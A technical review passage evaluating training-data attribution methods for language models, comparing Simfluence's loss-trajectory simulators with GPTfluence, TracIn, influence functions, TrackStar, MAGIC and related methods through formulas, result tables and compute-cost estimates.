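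All-steps MSE has a related problem, which could inflate the advantage of Simfluence-Linear over the additive variant. Suppose all training examples have the same parameters, so that every batch has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Simfluence-Linear then predicts that a loss of 5 falls to 2.4 after ten steps and levels off at 1. With identical examples, the additive variant can only predict a straight line, and a line from 5 that reaches 1 after 64 steps is still at 4.4 after ten. When real losses fall fast and then flatten, Simfluence-Linear can have a much lower error just because it can predict a curve. A useful baseline would be Simfluence-Linear with the same two parameters for every training example, which would show how much of its accuracy remains.

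There is some evidence that the simulator uses the curriculum. Guu and colleagues plot several runs in which it predicts many of the sudden rises and falls in the true loss, which a smooth average curve could not do. They don't measure how much using the curriculum contributes to the simulator's overall accuracy.

The held-out runs also closely resemble the runs used to fit the simulator. Each run trains on a random 64 of the same 100 examples, in random order, so two runs share about 41 examples on average. The experiments therefore test new random selections and orderings of familiar examples, but they don't directly test the deliberate curriculum changes that Guu and colleagues give as reasons for building a simulator.

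### The linear datamodeling score

A different measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), holds the test example fixed and varies the training data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it for attribution methods. They draw random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. If $f(z; S_j)$ is the resulting output on test example $z$, such as its loss, and $\tau_i$ is the method's score for training example $i$, then

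$$\text{LDS}(z) = \text{Spearman}_{j}\left( \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i,\; f(z; S_j) \right).$$

The final figure is the average correlation over test examples. Each correlation covers only one test example, so differences in difficulty between test examples can't raise the average. The predictor that always answers 0.1, 1 and 3 would give each test example the same prediction for every subset, so it would have no ranking to correlate with the true one.

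Park and colleagues define the score for sums because most attribution methods are additive. Heidari and colleagues point out that it then measures only how useful the additive scores are, since sets of examples can interact in different ways and still yield the same additive scores. But the correlation itself works with any prediction for a subset. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, apply it to a predictor that adds a term for interactions between examples. On five benchmarks with a 50-million-parameter language model, their method averaged 0.361 and TracIn averaged 0.174. (GRASP also calculates the individual scores differently, so the interaction term can't take all the credit.)

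Researchers could evaluate Simfluence-Linear this way by simulating a run for each subset and using the predicted final loss. However, LDS treats the order of the data as noise. In its full form, it averages the true outcome over repeated training runs on the same subset, with different data orders and starting parameters. A fair test would also average the simulated losses over several orders. To test predictions about order, researchers could instead keep the subset fixed, vary the order, and correlate the predicted and true losses.

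LDS is expensive because it requires so many models. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each. With too few repetitions, noise makes every method look worse. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that, for the ordinary Pearson correlation,

$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + v/R}},$$

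where $R$ is the number of training runs per subset and $v$ is the variance caused by random training differences divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. They estimate that $v$ is 3.43 for a small image classifier. Even a perfect predictor would then score only about 0.48 with one run per subset, or 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT, $v$ is 0.19, and a perfect predictor would score about 0.92 with a single run.

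Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate this noise and correct for it with as few as two runs per subset. Guu and colleagues ran each curriculum only once. They could compute a rough correlation for each test example from their ten held-out runs, but they could not tell whether a low value came from a poor simulator or noisy training.

### Influence functions went untested

Guu and colleagues show how influence functions fit into their framework but don't include them in the experiments. They chose TracIn because first-order methods like it had scaled better to large models and because adding up effects over training steps is closer to simulation. The first reason became weaker later in 2023, when Grosse, Bae and colleagues computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using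 an approximation of the Hessian that takes little compute to invert.

The Simfluence paper criticizes the assumptions of influence functions but doesn't measure their accuracy. Grosse and colleagues therefore overstate its evidence when they list it among works that found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks. Other studies provide direct evidence. For example, Park and colleagues found that estimators based on influence functions had low LDS values on standard image and language tasks.

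It is also unclear what a simulation test would show about influence functions. Following *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Grosse and colleagues explain that in networks that have not fully converged, influence functions approximate the effect of starting from the trained model and giving an example more weight, while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data. They don't approximate the effect of retraining. Influence functions thus concern small changes near the end of training, whereas Simfluence predicts whole runs from the beginning. Influence functions would probably predict loss trajectories badly, but that would not show that they estimate the effects of those small changes badly.

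SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues built from their derivation, would be a fairer competitor. It splits training into several stretches and combines their effects, so it can distinguish an example used early from one used late. It needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments), and it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier attribution methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. But it produces one score per example for each stretch, so it can't predict a loss trajectory without further work.

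### Computational cost

For $n$ training examples and $m$ test examples, Guu and colleagues estimate that Simfluence-Additive needs at least $2nm$ loss evaluations, and Simfluence-Linear twice as many because it has twice as many parameters. TracIn-CP needs $(n+m)$ gradients at each checkpoint. Guu and colleagues assume that a gradient takes about as much compute as two loss evaluations and that the dot products take none.

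With 1,536 training examples, 50 test examples and 10 checkpoints, Simfluence-Linear would need about 307,000 loss evaluations, and TracIn-CP would need the equivalent of 32,000. TracIn-CP would need more computation than Simfluence-Linear only above about 97 checkpoints. When there are far more training examples than test examples, the two methods need equal computation at roughly two checkpoints per test example.

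TracIn-CP is harder to use with large models because storing a gradient for every example at every checkpoint takes a lot of memory, so Guu and colleagues tested it only with IA3, which changes few parameters. Simfluence-Linear's storage needs don't grow with the size of the model.

These formulas leave out the training runs. TracIn-CP can use the checkpoints of a single run, while Simfluence-Linear used 22 runs in each experiment, including the two used to choose the penalty. Guu and colleagues call the need for these runs the real limiting factor, but suggest that developers often retrain a model several times anyway.

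However, measuring losses can take more compute than training. Simfluence assumes that a training step on four examples takes about as much compute as eight loss evaluations, so recording the loss on more than eight test examples after every step takes more compute than the step itself. With 50 test examples, it takes about six times as much. A team that already has plenty of training runs would still have to run these evaluations, and could add a new test example later only if it had saved checkpoints throughout those runs or was willing to repeat them.

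## How far has the approach been extended, and where does it stand?

Simfluence-Linear learns two numbers for every pair of training and test examples, so it can't predict the effect of an example that was missing from the fitting runs. Liu and colleagues built GPTfluence to remove this limit. It computes the two numbers from the text of the examples.

### Influence from text

GPTfluence first passes each example through a sentence encoder, a small pretrained model that turns a text into a vector. If $h_i$ is the vector for training example $z_i$ and $h$ is the vector for the test example, then

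$$A_i = (W^\top h_i) \cdot (U^\top h), \qquad B_i = (W'^\top h_i) \cdot (U'^\top h).$$

All pairs of examples share the matrices $W$, $U$, $W'$ and $U'$. Fitting adjusts their 11.4 million weights and leaves the encoder unchanged. Training examples with similar vectors get similar influence, so the simulator can pool evidence about them. A new example gets an estimate based on its text, whereas ridge regression would set both its parameters to 0.

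The general form of GPTfluence also uses several past losses, with a separate multiplicative factor for each:

$$L_t(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_j(c_t)\, L_{t-j}(z) + \beta(c_t).$$

GPTfluence's main experiments used $p = 1$, so its gains over Simfluence-Linear don't come from a longer memory. A training example's influence still doesn't depend on which other examples the model has seen, so GPTfluence can't represent the interaction between the two facts about Paris and France either.

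Liu and colleagues collected 352 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at six sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In some runs they fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on one of five tasks. In the others they used instruction tuning, which trains a model on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. The table gives instruction-tuning results averaged over five held-out runs per model.

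| Method | 410M, MSE | 410M, Spearman | 1B, MSE | 1B, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP (every step) | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.840 | 0.451 |
| Simfluence-Linear | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.537 | 0.737 |
| GPTfluence | 0.093 | 0.860 | 0.055 | 0.900 |

GPTfluence was clearly the most accurate. At 410 million parameters, Simfluence-Linear had a larger mean squared error than TracIn-CP but a smaller absolute error (0.361 against 0.426), probably because a minority of its predictions were far off. At the two larger model sizes, Simfluence-Linear beat TracIn-CP on both measures.

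In single-task fine-tuning, the gap in average correlation nearly closed, with GPTfluence at 0.933 and Simfluence-Linear at 0.931. GPTfluence's squared error was still lower (0.015 against 0.026). Liu and colleagues suggest that learning separate parameters for each example works less well on the more diverse data in instruction tuning. Simfluence-Linear may also have done worse there because it had less data per parameter. By the counts in their appendix, it had about three recorded steps per parameter in instruction tuning and about six in fine-tuning.

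The Simfluence-Linear baseline may also be weaker than the original. For fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent with early stopping and a fixed penalty, whereas Guu and colleagues solved the regression exactly and tuned the penalty.

The correlations also call for some caution. Liu and colleagues tested Grad-Dot, a cruder method that uses only the final model's gradients. At 410 million parameters, its average squared error was 6.479, about 16 times that of TracIn-CP, yet both had an average correlation of 0.421. Every method starts from the true initial loss, which probably determines much of the final ranking.

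### Unseen examples

The main reason to compute influence from text is to handle new examples, but the results on them are much weaker. The table gives final-step Spearman correlations for RTE, which Guu and colleagues also used, and WebNLG (turning structured data into sentences).

| Examples new to the simulator | RTE, fine-tuning | WebNLG, fine-tuning | RTE, instruction tuning | WebNLG, instruction tuning |
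|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.644 | 0.994 |
| Training examples | 0.913 | 0.892 | −0.082 | 0.358 |
| Test examples | −0.024 | 0.123 | −0.011 | 0.247 |
| Both | −0.024 | 0.190 | −0.047 | 0.072 |

The ranking is close to chance on RTE and poor on WebNLG when the test examples are new. TracIn-CP, which needs no earlier runs, scored 0.460 on RTE and 0.836 on WebNLG in instruction tuning, though perhaps on different test examples.

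Liu and colleagues emphasize that GPTfluence generalizes to new training examples. In fine-tuning, it still ranked test examples well, but its squared error rose about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG. Because the simulator had already seen these test examples, it may have ranked them by their usual difficulty without predicting much about the effect of the new training data. In instruction tuning, it no longer ranked test examples well.

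Liu and colleagues tested GPTfluence on finding mislabeled examples. They flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and used each method to decide which examples to check first. GPTfluence found about as many wrong labels as random checking and slightly fewer than TracIn-CP, but a classifier retrained on the corrected data was more accurate when GPTfluence had chosen the examples to check.

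### The obstacle to pretraining

All of these experiments involve fine-tuning on at most about a thousand examples per run. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues credit simulation-based methods, including Simfluence, with some of the best results in data attribution, but consider these methods intractable for pretraining because even one pretraining run is expensive. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on Simfluence.

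Chang and colleagues' pretraining data has 365 million examples, so Simfluence-Linear would need at least 730 million recorded steps. If a batch holds $k$ examples, a run with two passes through $n$ examples has $2n/k$ steps, and collecting $2n$ steps takes $k$ runs. The minimum number of complete pretraining runs therefore equals the batch size, which is often in the hundreds or thousands for language models. Simulators for the 5,415 factual questions they studied would need about 4 trillion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as their largest model has.

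GPTfluence avoids this growth in parameters but still needs repeated training runs. It would need far fewer if it could learn from a small sample of the data and generalize to the rest, but its results are weakest when it has to generalize this way.

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, which needs only one trained model. It compresses the gradient of each example to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it with estimates of the optimizer's scaling and the Hessian, and scales it to unit length. A training example's influence score for a test example is the dot product of their processed gradients. They applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full pretraining set of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

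Retraining such a model to check the scores wasn't possible, so the TrackStar study took one extra training step on each top-ranked example and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The examples TrackStar found had larger effects than those found by earlier gradient methods or keyword search, though keyword search was still better at finding passages that state the fact in question. This check resembles a single recorded step in Simfluence, but it is done only at the end of training, so it doesn't show what effect an example had when the model first saw it.

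Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested TrackStar and two related methods by training pairs of GPT-2-type models, one with and one without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. In cases where only the model trained on those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the methods ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

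### Predicting only the final result

Deng and colleagues place simulators in a category of their own among attribution methods, defined by the use of a substitute model to estimate the effect of training. Their main example is datamodels, which predict the final result from the set of training examples and ignore the steps in between. The common linear version is

$$\hat{f}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i,$$

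where $S$ is the training subset and regression estimates $b$ and the weights $w_i$ from models trained on many different subsets.

Simfluence-Additive makes the same kind of prediction for the final loss as a linear datamodel if every run uses each of its examples equally often. But a run with 64 steps provides 64 equations for fitting Simfluence and only one for fitting a datamodel. With a pool of 100 training examples, a linear datamodel has 101 unknowns and needs at least 101 runs for a unique solution without a regularization penalty, whereas Guu and colleagues fitted their simulators to 20 runs. A datamodel predicts the final result directly, so its errors can't build up from step to step, but it can't distinguish between two orders of the same data.

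### Following an example through one run

Other methods take order into account by examining a single run closely. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, which come from skipping one example at one step. If the model used $z_i$ at step $s$, skipping it would raise the final test loss by approximately

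$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(z, \theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla L(z_i, \theta_s),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. The last gradient is the original push from $z_i$, and the product describes how later steps change its effect.

Simfluence-Linear multiplies the effect of a change at one step by a single number, $\alpha$, at each later step. Wang and colleagues use matrices instead, so the effect can shrink in some directions and survive in others. A later example removes much of the effect of an earlier example $z_i$ if the two are similar and little if they are unrelated, a distinction Simfluence-Linear can't make.

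Everything in the formula except $\nabla L(z, \theta_T)$ depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues call this part the data value embedding. Once it has been computed, its dot product with $\nabla L(z, \theta_T)$ gives the score for any test example $z$. The method requires saving compressed gradients for every example during training. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 1% of a large text collection, the embeddings took up 171 GB. Computing them was about 16 times as fast as the equivalent stage of an efficient influence-function method.

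On a small digit classifier, the scores correlated well with the results of retraining, while influence functions correlated only weakly. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measures the resulting error and derives a corrected method. The table gives Spearman correlations with the true effect of skipping an example.

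| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling the optimizer helps in every case, but a high learning rate still causes large errors. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the parameters change linearly when an example is removed. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the example.

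Simfluence-Linear avoids this mismatch as long as new runs use the same optimizer and learning rate, because it learns from losses that the real optimizer produced.

### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of the final test loss with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through each step of the actual run, including the optimizer's calculations. It then predicts the effect of removing examples by adding up their derivatives.

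The predictions were very accurate for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the data, the predicted and true losses had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached about 0.25 for the classifier, and earlier methods did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the derivative is exact but the prediction extends it in a straight line.

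MAGIC has three main requirements: fixed starting parameters and data order, smooth effects from small changes to the data weights, and a separate backward pass for each test example. Each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 50 test examples would take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. By their own assumptions, Guu and colleagues' 22 runs, with 50 test losses measured after every step, took about as much compute as 160 runs without those measurements, so neither method clearly needs less compute for an experiment of that size.

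MAGIC and data value embeddings account for the order of examples in the actual training run, but they don't predict the effect of a different order. Simfluence can, though it hasn't been shown to predict the effect of removing small sets of examples as accurately as they do.

### Do the scores carry over to other runs?

*MathaMAGICal* tests MAGIC on small GPT-2-style models that learn arithmetic from scratch. MAGIC's scores predicted the results of retraining well over stretches of 100 steps, with linear datamodeling scores from 0.86 to 0.99 at four points in training. They failed over a full run, where the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, far beyond the limit of standard 32-bit arithmetic. Capping the derivative kept the numbers finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22, close to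 chance.

Even when the scores were accurate for one run, the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer. Correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Simfluence depends on this kind of transfer because it learns each example's parameters from past runs and applies them to new ones.

This finding makes it doubtful that per-example parameters would transfer between models trained from scratch, but it doesn't show that Simfluence fails. Guu and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same pretrained weights, which should make runs more alike. They also fitted each parameter to about 20 runs, and K and Søgaard's earlier results suggest that averaging over runs makes scores more stable.

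Broader patterns were more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every setting. Deleting all the worked examples for eight passes through the data reduced the test problems solved from 148 of 200 to zero. A simulator with parameters for types of data instead of individual examples might therefore transfer better and would need far fewer recorded steps.

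### Influence that changes sign

Simfluence-Linear also assumes that the current test loss captures everything relevant about how far training has progressed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how influence changes as a model learns in stages. Its toy network first learns to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helps with "sparrow" in the first stage because both are animals, but hurts in the second, when the network has to tell them apart. Retraining without "dog" confirmed that its influence changes sign.

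Simfluence-Linear can reproduce a reversal like this if the loss on "sparrow" falls past the break-even point for "dog".

The match has limits, however. If the test loss falls steadily, it can cross the break-even point only once, so the sign of the effect can change only once. With one example per batch, the change in loss is $(A-1)L + B$, which is linear in $L$, so the effect must be largest at the start or end of this fall. Lee and colleagues found that influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. When they removed examples for short periods, removal during the peak had the largest effect. Their influence measure isn't the same as the change in loss from a single step, but these results suggest that a linear model is too simple.

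The current loss also doesn't reliably show what stage of learning the network has reached, because a different curriculum might produce the same loss on "sparrow" by teaching the network about birds first.

Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia models. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar marks helped the model predict the closing ones, and vice versa, but this relationship soon reversed. Lee and colleagues warn that positive and negative effects like these may cancel out in methods that add up an example's effects over training, such as TracIn. A simulated loss trajectory would keep the effects separate.

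### Effects that fade

An example's effect can also disappear. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this directly by training 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, in eight groups of four. The models in each group were identical until step 200 of 9,536. Three then trained on a batch in which one of the 256 rows was altered to contain a 194-token passage, different for each model, while the fourth continued unchanged. This gave 24 pairs of altered and unaltered runs.

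Changing any row makes a run drift away from an otherwise identical one, so Speck and Shepard isolated the effect of a passage by comparing models that had received different passages. Fifty steps after seeing one of two passages of ordinary prose, models had a lower loss on it than models that had seen the other. The difference was 0.039 for the first passage and 0.044 for the second, and it had the same sign in all eight groups. By the end of training, they could no longer detect it for either passage. They would probably have detected the first effect if it had stayed at 0.039. For the second passage, they could reliably detect only effects above 0.079, so the original effect may have persisted.

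Simfluence-Linear can represent this fading with values of $\alpha$ below 1. For the first passage, the estimated difference fell from 0.039 to 0.0095 over about 9,300 steps, which corresponds to an average $\alpha$ of about 0.99985. An error of 0.0001 in that average would change the predicted final effect by a factor of about 2.5. Runs of this length would therefore require far more precise estimates of $\alpha$ than the 64-step runs where Guu and colleagues had their best results.
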